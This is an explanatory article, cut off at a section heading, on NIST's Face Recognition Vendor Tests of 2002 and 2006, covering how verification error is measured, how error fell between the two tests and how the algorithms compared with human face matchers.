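# NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Tests of 2002 and 2006 and the fall in face verification error

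## How face verification error is measured

In the Face Recognition Vendor Tests (FRVT) of 2002 and 2006, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested outside developers' face recognition algorithms on photographs the developers had never seen. Ten companies took part in 2002, and 22 organizations in 10 countries submitted algorithms for 2006. When systems accepted one impostor in 1,000, the best algorithms of 2002 wrongly rejected about 20% of legitimate users. The best algorithms of 2006, working from better photographs, wrongly rejected about 1%. People still cite this result in arguments about how quickly algorithms improve, because it predates deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large collections of examples. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) dates the arrival of deep learning in face recognition to Facebook's DeepFace model of 2014.

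### From two photographs to a decision

Verification means deciding whether two face images show the same person. In *Designing Biometric Evaluations and Challenge Problems for Face-Recognition Systems* (2006), the NIST scientist P. Jonathon Phillips, lead author of the reports on both tests, phrased it as the question "Am I who I say I am?" In identification, the question is "Who am I?", and the system has to search a database for an answer.

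Suppose a traveller at a border gate claims to be a certain person. The system already holds a photograph of that person in its gallery, the set of enrolled images. A camera takes a new photograph, called the probe. The algorithm reduces each image to a list of numbers, compares the two lists and returns a similarity score, which is higher the more alike the faces are. The system accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold that its operator chose beforehand, and rejects it otherwise.

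Such a system can go wrong by rejecting a legitimate user or by accepting an impostor. Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues (2009), in *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results*, define a rate for each error at a threshold t:

- False reject rate: FRR(t) = same-person scores below t ÷ all same-person scores
- False accept rate: FAR(t) = different-person scores at or above t ÷ all different-person scores

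Moving the threshold to reduce one error rate tends to increase the other. Suppose five same-person comparisons score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and five different-person comparisons score 0.65, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.55 rejects one legitimate user and accepts one impostor, so both rates are 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.68 rejects every impostor but doubles the FRR to 40%, while lowering it to 0.35 accepts every legitimate user but doubles the FAR to 40%. An algorithm could avoid this trade-off only by scoring every same-person pair above every different-person pair.

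An error rate means little on its own, because a system that admits everybody has a false reject rate (FRR) of zero but a false accept rate (FAR) of 100%. *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (Phillips, Martin and colleagues, 2000) contrasts a bank's cash machine with the door to a secure area. The bank mainly wants to avoid irritating customers, so it keeps the FRR low and tolerates more false accepts. The door to a secure area needs a low FAR, even if more legitimate users are rejected.

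The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the whole trade-off by plotting the FRR against the FAR at every threshold. Both errors are zero in the bottom left corner, so a better algorithm's curve runs closer to that corner. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) instead put the verification rate, which is one minus the FRR, on the vertical axis, so an 80% verification rate in that report means an FRR of 20%. If two algorithms' curves cross, their ranking depends on the FAR at which they are compared.

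A comparison therefore needs a fixed operating point, and these tests usually use a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. The choice was partly statistical. The smaller experiments of 2006 had about 300 people and 750,000 different-person comparisons. Phillips and colleagues calculated that such an experiment would yield only about seven false accepts at a FAR of 1 in 100,000 and about seventy at 1 in 10,000, both too few for a firm comparison. The same people also appear in thousands of comparisons, so the errors are not independent. At 1 in 1,000, the experiment would yield about 750 false accepts.

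Suppose 1,000 legitimate users and 1,000 impostors each make one claim of identity to a system with a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.001. If the false reject rate (FRR) is 0.20, the system admits 800 of the legitimate users and rejects 200. If the FRR is 0.01, it admits 990 and rejects ten. In both cases it admits one impostor on average, because the testers set each algorithm's threshold to give the same FAR. At a staffed gate, the lower FRR would cut the number of manual checks on legitimate travellers from 200 to ten. The tests drew their impostors from the other people in the data, so someone who deliberately impersonated a lookalike would probably get through more often than once in 1,000 tries.

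Identification creates more chances for a false match than verification because it compares a photograph with many others. The 2002 test had a gallery of 37,437 people. Comparing one stranger's photograph with all of them, at a threshold that gives a FAR of 0.001, would produce about 37 false matches on average. A search system therefore needs a much stricter threshold or a person to sort through the candidates, and its error rates depend on the size of the gallery. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) reports that recent systems miss 0.13% of matches in searches of 12.4 million faces, but this identification error rate is not directly comparable with the verification error rates of 20% and 1%.

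One technique blurs the boundary between the two tasks. Some probes score fairly high against almost everyone, and a common threshold is too lenient for them. Normalization corrects for this by looking at how the probe scores against the rest of the gallery. Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011), in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, give a simple version:

normalized score = (score − mean) ÷ standard deviation

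The mean and standard deviation come from all the scores between that probe and the gallery. A score of 0.7 then counts for more if the probe's other scores cluster around 0.2 than if they cluster around 0.6. In the 2002 test, normalization raised the verification rate of one company, Eyematic, by 8.9 percentage points at a FAR of 0.001. As expected, it did not improve identification, because rescaling all of a probe's scores together leaves their order unchanged. Normalization requires a gallery, so it cannot help someone who has only two photographs. In 2006 every participant had to submit an algorithm that compared two images in isolation, and could also submit one that adjusted to the gallery.

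### Face algorithms before deep learning

The eigenface method, which Turk and Pentland published in 1991, is a simple way to compute a similarity score. The program first aligns the face, typically by rotating and scaling the picture so that the eyes fall in a standard place. Without this step, it would compare one person's cheek with another's nose. It then treats the picture as a list of brightness values, so an image of 100 by 100 pixels becomes 10,000 numbers.

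Most of those numbers are redundant, since faces resemble one another. From a set of training photographs the program computes an average face and then the main patterns in which the photographs depart from it. These patterns are the principal components of the set, and because each one is itself a face-sized image, they go by the name of eigenfaces. As the university lecture notes *Eigenfaces for Face Detection/Recognition* set it out, the program keeps only a few of them and approximates any new face as

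face ≈ average face + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_K u_K

where u₁ to u_K are the eigenfaces and the weights w₁ to w_K say how much of each the picture contains. With 100 eigenfaces, 10,000 brightness values shrink to 100 weights. To compare two photographs, the program measures the distance between their weights. A small distance means a high similarity score.

The program is given no description of facial features, and Turk and Pentland's original paper, *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, notes that the components need not correspond to eyes, ears or noses. They capture whatever varies most across the training pictures, and much of that variation may come from lighting or expression. Moving a lamp to the other side of the room can change the weights as much as changing the person does, and Kim and colleagues list both lighting and expression among the method's limitations.

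Wiskott, Fellous and colleagues (1997), in *Face Recognition by Elastic Bunch Graph Matching*, represented each face as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, with the points placed on landmarks such as the eyes and mouth. At each point, the program records the output of a bank of Gabor wavelets, small striped filters that respond to light and dark bands of a given width and direction. Wiskott and colleagues (1999), in a later chapter with the same title, call each set of filter outputs a jet. To find the landmarks in a new picture, the program fits a flexible template built from a few sample faces, then compares the resulting graph with the stored ones. Because the graph can stretch, the method works better on a turned head than a rigid pixel-by-pixel comparison does.

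Both methods were among the entries in the government tests of the 1990s. Most details of the systems that companies entered in 2002 and 2006 are unknown. NIST scored only the systems' output, and for the 2006 face algorithms in its published results, Phillips and colleagues could cite technical descriptions from only two participants, the University of Houston and the company Viisage. The tests can therefore show that error fell, but they provide little evidence of which ideas reduced it.

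### Why NIST kept the images secret

Before the 1990s, developers tested their own face recognition systems. Phillips describes results from small private databases, usually of fewer than 100 people, and from programs that needed someone to mark the position of the eyes. Developers reported almost perfect performance for many of these systems, and nobody could tell which was better. The Face Recognition Technology program (FERET) introduced common tests in 1994, 1995 and 1996. The FRVT series followed in 2000, 2002 and 2006, by which time commercial products were on the market.

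The central rule was to sequester the test images, keeping them from developers until the test. Developers who can see the images can tune a program to do well on those faces without improving it on new ones. In 2002 participants had to finish all tuning before they arrived at a naval base in Dahlgren, Virginia, where they had 264 hours, under government supervision, to compute about 15 billion similarity scores in the main test. Every image had its own random identifier, so file names could not be used to tell which images showed the same person. The 2006 rules were stricter. Participants submitted finished programs, and NIST ran them on its own servers, which had no internet connection. NIST also made sure that no one in the practice images developers had received from the preceding research program appeared in the new test sets.

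NIST's second safeguard was independence. Phillips and colleagues define an independent evaluator as an institution that has no formal ties to the participants and does not benefit from the results. This protects against a test that favours one vendor, but the test can still favour some uses of face recognition over others. The sponsors in 2002 included the FBI, the State Department and the Transportation Security Administration, all possible users of the technology. Raji and Fried argue that the needs of such influential parties have shaped which tasks and images the field uses to evaluate its systems. The results should therefore be applied to other uses with care, though this does not suggest that NIST scored the algorithms wrongly.

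Both FRVTs were technology evaluations, which measure algorithms on a fixed collection of images so that every participant faces the same problem. Phillips, Martin and colleagues distinguish this from a scenario evaluation, which tests complete systems, including cameras, in a simulated application, and from an operational evaluation, which measures one system at one site. A technology evaluation leaves out much that matters in the field. In 2006, for example, NIST recalculated the threshold for each subset of the gallery to keep the false accept rate at 0.001. An operator who sets the threshold once will see that rate drift when the crowd changes.

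Field results can also look much worse than test results simply because they measure something different. Raji and Fried cite a 2019 finding that 81% of the suspects flagged by a London police system were wrongly identified. That figure is the share of alarms that were wrong, whereas the FAR is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as matches. A system that wrongly flags one passer-by in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms in a crowd of 10,000. If it also caught two people who were on the list, ten of its twelve alarms, or 83%, would be wrong. The police figure is therefore compatible with a low error rate per face, though this doesn't make the errors less serious for the people stopped.

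The remaining design problem was how hard to make the test. NIST's evaluators called it the "three bears" problem because the test, like the porridge in the nursery tale, had to avoid both extremes. A test cannot separate the algorithms if they all score close to 100%, and Phillips and colleagues add that very high scores suggest an exercise in tuning algorithms. If every algorithm fails, the test cannot show which problems the field has solved. The evaluators therefore included image sets of different difficulty and looked for a spread of scores.

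Measured error depends heavily on the choice of images. In a later NIST exercise, *The Good, the Bad, & the Ugly Face Challenge Problem*, Beveridge, Draper and colleagues combined the output of three of the top performers from 2006 and tested the combination on three sets of frontal photographs, graded by difficulty. At a FAR of 0.001, the FRR was 2% on the easy pairs, 20% on the average ones and 85% on the hard ones. Switching from the average pairs to the easy ones thus cut the error by a factor of ten with no change in the algorithms.

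## What the 2002 and 2006 tests found on unseen images

### The visa photographs of 2002

Eight of the ten companies in FRVT 2002 entered its largest test, which used photographs of Mexican visa applicants from the US State Department's archive. NIST drew 121,589 images of 37,437 people from the archive, with at least three of each person. Consular offices took them between 1996 and 2002 with standard equipment, so the pictures are fairly uniform. The applicant faces the camera to within about ten degrees, usually with a neutral expression and against a plain background. The pictures are small, with about 75 pixels between the centres of the eyes and files of roughly 10,000 bytes.

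Each program had to compare every image with every image in the set, making more than 15,000 comparisons a second to finish in time. NIST then put each person's oldest photograph in the gallery and used two later ones as probes, some taken about three years afterwards.

Phillips and colleagues report that Cognitec and Identix each verified 82% of legitimate users at a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.001, and Eyematic 79%. These results correspond to false reject rates (FRRs) of 18% and 21%, which are usually rounded to 20% for 2002. At a more lenient FAR of 0.01, the same three companies rejected 10%, 10% and 13% of legitimate users. The other five companies did much worse, and the weakest rejected 66% even at the lenient setting.

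Phillips and colleagues found that the leading systems' error on comparable experiments, with indoor photographs taken on different days, had fallen by about 50% since FRVT 2000. Outdoor photographs remained a serious problem. In a smaller test, the best system rejected 5% of legitimate users at a false accept rate of 0.01 when both pictures came from the same indoor session, and 46% when the second picture was taken outdoors on the same day. Filling the gallery with outdoor photographs as well did not help, so the mismatch between indoor and outdoor pictures was not the only cause.

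The visa set was large enough to show how results varied with time and with the people photographed. The clearest figures are for identification and are not comparable with the verification rates above. For the top systems, the share of people correctly identified fell by about five percentage points for each year between the two photographs, while verification declined more slowly. The top systems correctly identified 62% of people aged 18 to 22 and 74% of those aged 38 to 42. They also did six to nine points better on men than on women, though this gap narrowed with age. In verification, all eight systems accepted a larger share of legitimate men than of legitimate women, but four of them also made more false accepts for men, so neither sex was clearly easier for those four to verify.

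NIST also tried newer techniques, including the morphable model, a program that fits a three-dimensional head to a photograph and redraws the face as if it were looking straight ahead. On faces turned to the left or right, this raised Identix's identification rate from 26% to 84% in a gallery of 87 people. Video clips gave the leading systems no advantage over single photographs.

### The Face Recognition Grand Challenge

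A development programme, the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, followed from May 2004 to March 2006, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006*. It aimed to cut error by a factor of ten. In *Preliminary Face Recognition Grand Challenge Results*, Phillips, Flynn and colleagues took the 20% FRR of 2002 as the starting point, which made the target 2% at the same FAR of 0.001.

The organizers expected much of the improvement to come from richer images. They gave researchers about 50,000 recordings made at the University of Notre Dame, including high-resolution photographs and 3D scans, and set six experiments. Some used a single studio photograph of each person, and others used four photographs or a 3D scan. One matched studio portraits against pictures taken in hallways, in atria and outdoors.

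The programme also supplied a training set of 12,776 images, while the largest previous standard set had 501. In one participant's experiments, increasing the number of training images from 1,623 to 6,388 cut the FRR from 13% to 8% on studio photographs, and from 36% to 24% when the lighting varied.

By January 2005, 19 groups had submitted scores. The best false rejection rate on single studio photographs was 1%, and the median was 9%. With four photographs per person, the median fell to 0.1%, a much bigger gain than most changes of algorithm could offer. Phillips and colleagues did not treat these results as proof that researchers had met the target, because the participants had computed the scores themselves on images they already had, knowing who was in them. FRVT 2006 then tested performance on new faces.

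### The 2006 test

Developers had to deliver their programs by 30 January 2006. NIST ran them on its own servers, each with a single 3.6 GHz Pentium 4 processor, so nobody could gain by bringing a faster computer. NIST published results only for programs that completed the large-scale tests, and the main comparison of still photographs covers nine of the 22 organizations.

There were three sets of still photographs. Notre Dame supplied the very-high-resolution set and the 3D scans, Sandia National Laboratories supplied the high-resolution set, and the low-resolution set consisted of the visa images from 2002. The table gives the best results that *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2007) reports for each set under controlled lighting, at a FAR of 0.001.

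| Image set | People | Images | Partitions | Pixels between the eyes | Best program | FRR (middle half of results) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notre Dame, very high resolution | 336 | 7,496 | 26 | 400 | Neven Vision | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| Sandia, high resolution | 263 | 14,365 | 20 | 350 | Neven Vision | 2.1% to 2.3% |
| Visa images, low resolution | 36,000 | 108,000 | 12 | 75 | Toshiba | 2.4% to 2.7% |
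| Notre Dame, 3D scans | 330 | 3,589 | 13 | n/a | Viisage | 0.5% to 1.5% |

NIST divided the gallery into partitions and calculated a separate FRR for each, so the results are given as ranges from the 25th to the 75th percentile. On the Notre Dame photographs, four programs from three companies (Neven Vision, Viisage and Cognitec) met the Grand Challenge target of 2%.

These ranges can make the laboratory results look firmer than they are. For the Notre Dame photographs, NIST split up only the gallery and compared every part with the same set of probes, so the 26 results are not independent. They all depend on the same 336 people. If a program had always rejected three of those people, they alone would have produced an FRR of about 0.9%, assuming everyone appeared equally often. The twelve visa galleries, by contrast, held 3,000 different people each. Toshiba's 2.6% there is a much better-supported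 estimate because it represents nearly 1,900 rejections out of 72,000 legitimate claims.

The figures in the table are also the best results from programs that varied widely, and no single program achieved all of them. Toshiba led on the visa images, but on at least one of the other sets its FRR was above about 15%, the upper limit of the graph. Phillips and colleagues explain in the later journal version that Toshiba had designed its algorithm for lower-resolution pictures such as passport photographs. Identix, a joint leader in 2002, also exceeded the graph's limit on at least one set. Neven Vision's results varied by image set too, with about 1% of legitimate users rejected on the Notre Dame photographs, 2% on Sandia's and 5% on the visa images.

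No earlier independent test had measured 3D face recognition. A 3D scan records the shape of the face as well as its surface appearance, or texture. Viisage's program, which used both, had a median FRR of 1%. The University of Houston's used shape alone and had an FRR of about 5%. The advantage over ordinary photography was small at best. Viisage's own program for still photographs scored 1.0% to 1.7% on the Notre Dame portraits, which overlaps with its 3D range. However, the 3D scans all came from indoor sessions with suitable lighting, so the test provided little evidence of 3D's main strength, which is that the shape of a face does not change with the lighting.

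NIST tested iris recognition alongside FRVT 2006, partly with the same volunteers. The best iris program rejected 1.1% to 1.4% of legitimate users, about the same as the best face programs. The comparison somewhat favors face recognition, because the iris set deliberately included images that the scanner's own quality checks would have discarded.

### Matching faces across changes in lighting

All of those results come from controlled lighting. A harder experiment kept studio portraits in the gallery but used probes taken in places such as hallways and outdoors. The best program on the Notre Dame images, from the Samsung Advanced Institute of Technology, rejected 10.3% to 13.0% of legitimate users at a FAR of 0.001. On the Sandia images, the best program was Viisage's, at 11.9% to 14.6%. NIST also used Sandia photographs in its comparison with human face matchers.

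The lowest FRR reported on the equivalent Grand Challenge experiment in January 2005 was 24%, followed by 39% and 56%. In 2006, four organizations beat 24% on both image sets. The improvement is more impressive because the faces were unfamiliar to them, whereas the earlier groups had worked with images they already had. But the photographs were different, so the fall from 24% to between 10% and 15% does not exactly measure a year's progress.

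Lighting still had a large effect. On the Notre Dame images, the best median FRR was 0.8% with studio probes and 11% with uncontrolled ones. Smaller faces may explain some of the difference, since the distance between the eyes fell from 400 pixels to 190, but size was probably not the main cause. Faces in the uncontrolled Sandia images were smaller still, with 110 pixels between the eyes, and the programs as a group did no worse on them.

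### How much of the gain came from better algorithms

The twentyfold fall from 20% to 1% compares 2002 programs on visa photographs with 2006 programs on studio portraits. The visa images allow a fairer comparison because NIST used them in both years and divided them into the same twelve galleries. In the 2007 report, Phillips and colleagues credited algorithm design with a four- to sixfold improvement, depending on the program. Neven Vision, Viisage, Cognitec and Sagem all rejected about 5% of legitimate users on these images, a quarter of the 2002 level. Toshiba's median of 2.6% implies a factor of 7.7, which Phillips and colleagues adopted in the journal version. Measured from the 18% error rate that Cognitec and Identix actually had in 2002, Toshiba's improvement is closer to a factor of seven.

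The higher figure is right for the best results anyone could get with visa photographs, but it exaggerates the progress of general-purpose programs, for which a factor of about four is more typical. Cognitec's FRR, for instance, fell from 18% to about 5%, and normalization may explain part of that, since the company submitted a normalized program in 2006 but not in 2002. A consulate that kept its old cameras and bought new software could have expected to turn away between an eighth and a quarter as many legitimate applicants as before.

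"Algorithm design" here covers everything inside the program, including whatever it had learned from a larger collection of training photographs. The Grand Challenge experiments suggest that such training could matter a good deal, but FRVT 2006 did not measure its effect separately.

The rest of the fall came with the change of photographs. The Notre Dame portraits had more than five times as many pixels between the eyes as the visa images, and so about 28 times as many pixels covering the face. At that level of detail, a program can use the skin itself. In MIT Technology Review's *Better Face-Recognition Software*, Ralph Gross of Carnegie Mellon University described how programs could analyse lines, pores and skin texture, and estimated that adding this analysis could raise accurate identification by 20% to 25%. Phillips told the magazine that the tenfold improvement was largely due to algorithms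 for high-resolution photographs and 3D scans.

Steadier lighting also helped, by removing variation unrelated to identity, so two pictures of one person looked more alike. Neven Vision's FRR was more than twice as high on the Sandia portraits as on Notre Dame's. Resolution alone cannot explain the difference, because the faces were almost the same size. Lighting may be part of the reason, but so may the time between pictures of the same person, which was up to 20 months for Sandia and at most eight months for Notre Dame.

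The visa images also differed from the Notre Dame portraits in the time between pictures of the same person, which could be three years in the visa set. This difference would have made the Notre Dame test easier. The people photographed probably made it harder, because 92% were aged 18 to 29 and 62% were women, and the 2002 systems had recognized both groups less accurately. The effect attributed to "better photographs" therefore includes the effects of all the other differences between the two sets.

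The factor of twenty cannot be divided cleanly between algorithms and photographs, because better photographs did not help every program equally. If they had, a factor of four from algorithms would leave a factor of five for the photographs, and a factor of 7.7 would leave 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where every halving of error counts the same, the share due to algorithms would then be between just under half and about two-thirds. The next table shows how programs of different ages responded to the change in photographs. Its first row is a version of the eigenface method that Phillips and colleagues ran on every image set as a baseline.

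| Program | FRR on visa images | FRR on Notre Dame portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenface method | 80% | 39% |
| Best programs of 2002 | about 20% | no result |
| Sagem, 2006 | about 5% | similar |
| Neven Vision, 2006 | about 5% | 0.8% |

The better photographs halved the error of the eigenface program, made no clear difference to Sagem's and cut Neven Vision's by a factor of about six. The eigenface result may overstate the benefit of the new photographs, because the program had trained on Grand Challenge images, which also came from Notre Dame. Phillips and colleagues point out that developers had built new techniques specifically to exploit large, high-quality photographs. Those techniques achieve little without such photographs, and an older program gains less from them, so part of the improvement came from using the two together.

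A score for the best 2002 programs on the Notre Dame portraits would largely show how much of the fall in error came from better algorithms. If the new photographs had only halved those programs' error, as with the eigenface method, the programs would have rejected about 10% of legitimate users, and Neven Vision's 0.8% would be a twelvefold improvement in algorithms. If the photographs had helped them as much as they helped Neven Vision's program, the 2002 programs would have rejected about 3%, and the improvement in algorithms would be only fourfold.

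## How the 2006 algorithms compared with human face matchers

A border agency can tell whether software with a 1% error rate would do better than its officers only if it also knows the officers' error rate. O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues pointed out in *Face Recognition Algorithms Surpass Humans* (2007) that people still did most of the face matching in security work, yet almost nobody had compared their accuracy with that of algorithms. FRVT 2006 was the first biometric evaluation to test people and algorithms on the same photographs.

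### The experiment

Phillips and colleagues recruited 26 undergraduates at the University of Texas at Dallas and asked them to judge 80 pairs of faces, half of them male and half female. One picture in each pair was a studio portrait from the Sandia set. The other was taken in a hallway, in a conference room or outdoors. Half of the pairs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for two seconds, and the student then pressed one of five keys: sure they are the same person, think they are the same, don't know, think they are different, or sure they are different.

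These ratings work like an algorithm's similarity scores. A five-point scale has four possible cut-offs between "same" and "different", and each gives one point on an ROC curve. Suppose students answer "sure same" for 40% of the same-person pairs and 5% of the different-person pairs, and "think same" for another 30% and 15%. If only "sure same" counts as a match, the false reject rate (FRR) is 60% and the false accept rate (FAR) is 5%. If "think same" counts as well, the FRR falls to 30% and the FAR rises to 20%. Counting "don't know" as a match too, and then "think different", gives the other two points.

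Phillips and colleagues then drew an ROC curve for each of seven algorithms, using its scores for the same 80 pairs. At the students' strictest point, a FAR of 0.05, six of the seven algorithms did as well as the students or better. Tsinghua University's program did better than the students at all four points, and the programs from Viisage and the Samsung Advanced Institute of Technology (SAIT) were comparable with the students at all four.

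The 2007 report is inconsistent about how many algorithms matched or beat people at low false accept rates. Its opening summary gives seven, but the section on the experiment gives six of seven. Phillips and colleagues kept only the six in the later journal version, so six is almost certainly correct. By then the broader claim had reached the press. Route Fifty's *That face! Those eyes! How recognizable?* (2007) reported that the best systems "outperform humans".

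### How the choice of pairs affected the result

The 80 pairs came from about 10 million that the algorithms had compared in the test with uncontrolled lighting. To get pairs of moderate difficulty, Phillips and colleagues considered only those that between three and five of eight algorithms had classified correctly at a FAR of 0.001.

This filter made the programs look much worse than usual. At that threshold, the eight programs were wrong on roughly half of the chosen pairs, which is no better than chance. Across all the Sandia pairs, the best program wrongly rejected only about 13% of same-person pairs at the same FAR. The researchers did not also select pairs that people found hard, so if people and programs struggle with different faces, the filter handicapped the programs more than the students.

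Other features of the design helped the programs. The filter removed every pair that six or more of the eight filtering programs got wrong, and people might have done well on some of those. The programs from Tsinghua, Viisage and SAIT were normalized versions, which adjust to the gallery, whereas the students saw only two pictures at a time. Those eight filtering programs compared two images in isolation, so the filter did not directly target the normalized programs' mistakes.

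The published results do not show which of these effects was larger, but they suggest that the choice of pairs mattered. Viisage had the lowest FRR on the full set of Sandia pairs, and Tsinghua was not among the four organizations that beat the earlier best of 24% on both image sets. Yet Tsinghua came first on the 80 selected pairs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which programs would beat people on a typical set of photographs.

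The operating point also complicates the comparison, because a FAR of 0.05 is fifty times looser than the 0.001 used for the headline machine results. With only 40 different-person pairs, one false accept gives a rate of 0.025, so the experiment could not measure performance at 0.001. However, the usual 0.001 covers all pairings of different people, many of whom look nothing alike, while the 0.05 covers only pairs that at least three programs had wrongly accepted. The eight programs accepted about half of those pairs at their usual thresholds, so most programs would have needed a stricter threshold to accept only 5%. Nobody measured how often the students would have accepted a randomly chosen stranger, so it is unknown how people and programs would compare on ordinary impostors at a FAR of 0.001.

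### Unfamiliar faces and untrained viewers

The students had never seen any of the faces before. Phillips and colleagues acknowledged in the 2007 report that people are far better at recognizing faces they know, but its abstract states only that the best algorithms "were more accurate than humans". The abstract of the journal version adds "on unfamiliar faces". The results therefore can't be generalized to all human face recognition, but the test suits its intended use, since a border officer rarely knows the traveller.

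O'Toole and colleagues had already found that limiting students to two seconds per pair made little difference to their accuracy. In their study, 22 students with unlimited time were no more accurate than 49 others who had two seconds. Accuracy fell clearly only in a third group, which had half a second. It also held steady throughout the session, so tiredness probably does not explain the students' errors. These results are weak evidence of how accurate a trained examiner could be with several days and image-measurement tools.

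O'Toole and colleagues had designed their study to compare people with seven algorithms from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge. They also chose pairs differently, starting with 128 million that each had one studio picture and one in uncontrolled light. They kept only white people and matched each pair by sex, so that neither people nor programs could rely on obvious differences. They then used a version of the eigenface method to score how similar the two pictures in each pair were. A same-person pair counted as easy if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average for such pairs, and difficult if it was more than two below. For different-person pairs, they reversed the rule.

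On 120 easy pairs, six of the seven algorithms were more accurate than the students, and the seventh was more accurate only at low false accept rates. On 120 difficult pairs, three algorithms were more accurate than the students and four were less accurate. O'Toole and colleagues suggest that the easy pairs may be pairs of very similar images, which suit an algorithm that compares images closely. They were less sure why three algorithms also did better on difficult pairs. Two of those three had been trained on several pictures of each person and may have learned how a face's appearance changes with the lighting.

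The eigenface method was not one of the seven competitors, so this selection was less directly tied to their mistakes than the one in FRVT 2006. The algorithms' scores were a weakness because they were the developers' own Grand Challenge results. FRVT 2006 repeated the comparison on sequestered images, and the results of the two studies broadly agree on difficult pairs. Neither study shows that the algorithms were good in absolute terms. Across the full Grand Challenge experiment, the seven algorithms had a median FRR of 58% at a FAR of 0.001. Some of them beat the students because people also find it hard to match strangers' faces across changes in lighting.

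A third comparison, *Comparing Human and Automatic Face Recognition Performance* (Adler and Schuckers, 2007), used police mugshots in which pictures of the same person were taken an average of 6.5 years apart. In July 1999, 21 employees of a Canadian technology company judged as many of 540 randomly assembled pairs as they could without tiring. They had no time limit and took about ten seconds per pair. Between 1999 and 2006, Adler and Schuckers ran 15 commercial programs on the same pairs and compared the best program of each test year with each person.

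The best program of 1999 performed about as well as the worst of the human volunteers. By 2006, 29.2% of the volunteers did better than the best program and 37.5% did worse. For the remaining third, neither was ahead throughout the range that Adler and Schuckers compared. (These percentages fit a group of 24, not the stated 21, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.) The best volunteer made about a tenth as many errors as the worst, so whether algorithms are "better than humans" depends heavily on which humans are in the sample.

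This study avoids several of the problems with FRVT 2006, since nobody used algorithms to select the pairs and the viewers were motivated and unhurried. Its result is also more modest, with the best program of 2006 slightly ahead of the typical person. The mugshots were publicly available, so vendors may have used them in development, which could have favored the programs, though Adler and Schuckers thought the effect would be small. The researchers also did not match the different-person pairs by sex or ethnicity, which may have made many of them easy for people. The comparison covered error rates of roughly 15%, so it too is weak evidence about a system that accepts one impostor in 1,000.

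### Trained examiners and deep learning

None of these early studies tested people who match faces for a living. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) did so in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, using 20 very difficult pairs. They tested forensic facial examiners, who prepare detailed comparisons that courts may use, facial reviewers, who make faster judgments to help generate leads, and super-recognizers, who have exceptional natural ability. Fingerprint examiners and students served as control groups. The researchers also ran four deep-learning algorithms on the same pairs.

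The study measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random same-person pair gets a higher score than a random different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Group or algorithm | Number of people | Accuracy (median for people) |
|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm, 2017 | n/a | 0.96 |
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
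| Second algorithm, 2017 | n/a | 0.85 |
| Super-recognizers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Algorithm, 2016 | n/a | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm, 2015 | n/a | 0.68 |

Students came last, and they had supplied the human benchmark in 2006, so that benchmark was fairly low. But this table probably exaggerates how far the students trailed. The specialists and fingerprint examiners had three months and could use image software, while the students finished in one session. The researchers had also screened for pairs that earlier students tended to get wrong.

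The researchers also drew eight of the 20 pairs from a pool on which the FRVT 2006 algorithms had failed completely, scoring pictures of the same person as less alike than pictures of different people. The new algorithms' scores therefore show progress on cases the older ones got wrong. The ranking at the top is less certain, because 12 same-person and eight different-person pairs allow only 96 comparisons between a same-person pair and a different-person pair, and the gap between 0.93 and 0.96 amounts to about three of them. The best algorithm still did worse than 35% of the examiners.

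Combining people and algorithms gave the most accurate results. When Phillips and colleagues averaged one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores, the median accuracy was a perfect 1.0, higher than when they averaged two examiners' ratings. Averaging helps most when the partners make different mistakes. Phillips, O'Toole and Narvekar (2008) had already reported in *Humans versus Algorithms* that people and the 2006 algorithms made different mistakes, and that combining their scores improved identification.

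### People checking an algorithm's matches

In practice, an algorithm usually declares a match and a person then checks it, often without formal training in comparing faces. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, tested how well 801 untrained volunteers could catch the mistakes of four current commercial algorithms. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of high-quality portraits, nine of which showed two different people whom an algorithm would wrongly match at one or more common thresholds.

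The volunteers failed to spot under 10% of the false matches at false accept rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, but over 20% at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. A stricter threshold leaves only the closest lookalikes, which people also find hard to tell apart. At the strictest thresholds, the share of false matches that volunteers missed varied almost twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy.

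A stricter threshold would still let fewer impostors through overall. In 10 million comparisons between different people, a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would produce 10,000 false matches, and reviewers with these miss rates would overlook roughly 900 of them. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 would produce 100 false matches, and the reviewers would overlook about 20.

Checking can also lead to legitimate users being rejected. The volunteers failed to confirm a third of the genuine matches, though Edakoth and colleagues had chosen the ones with the lowest scores. The volunteers may also have caught more false matches than working reviewers would. Three-quarters of their pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged them to answer "different". They also did not know what the algorithm had decided, and a reviewer who knows that it has declared a match may be more inclined to accept it.

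## Whether error halved every two years, and how the trend was used

In 2010 NIST ran new algorithms on the visa photographs from the 2002 and 2006 tests. The best algorithm, from the Japanese company NEC, wrongly rejected 0.3% of legitimate users at a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.001. The best algorithm of 2006 had rejected 2.6%, and the best of 2002 about 20%. Grother, Quinn and Phillips (2011), in *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010*, combined these results with older ones in a series that starts in 1993.

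### The series from 1993 to 2010

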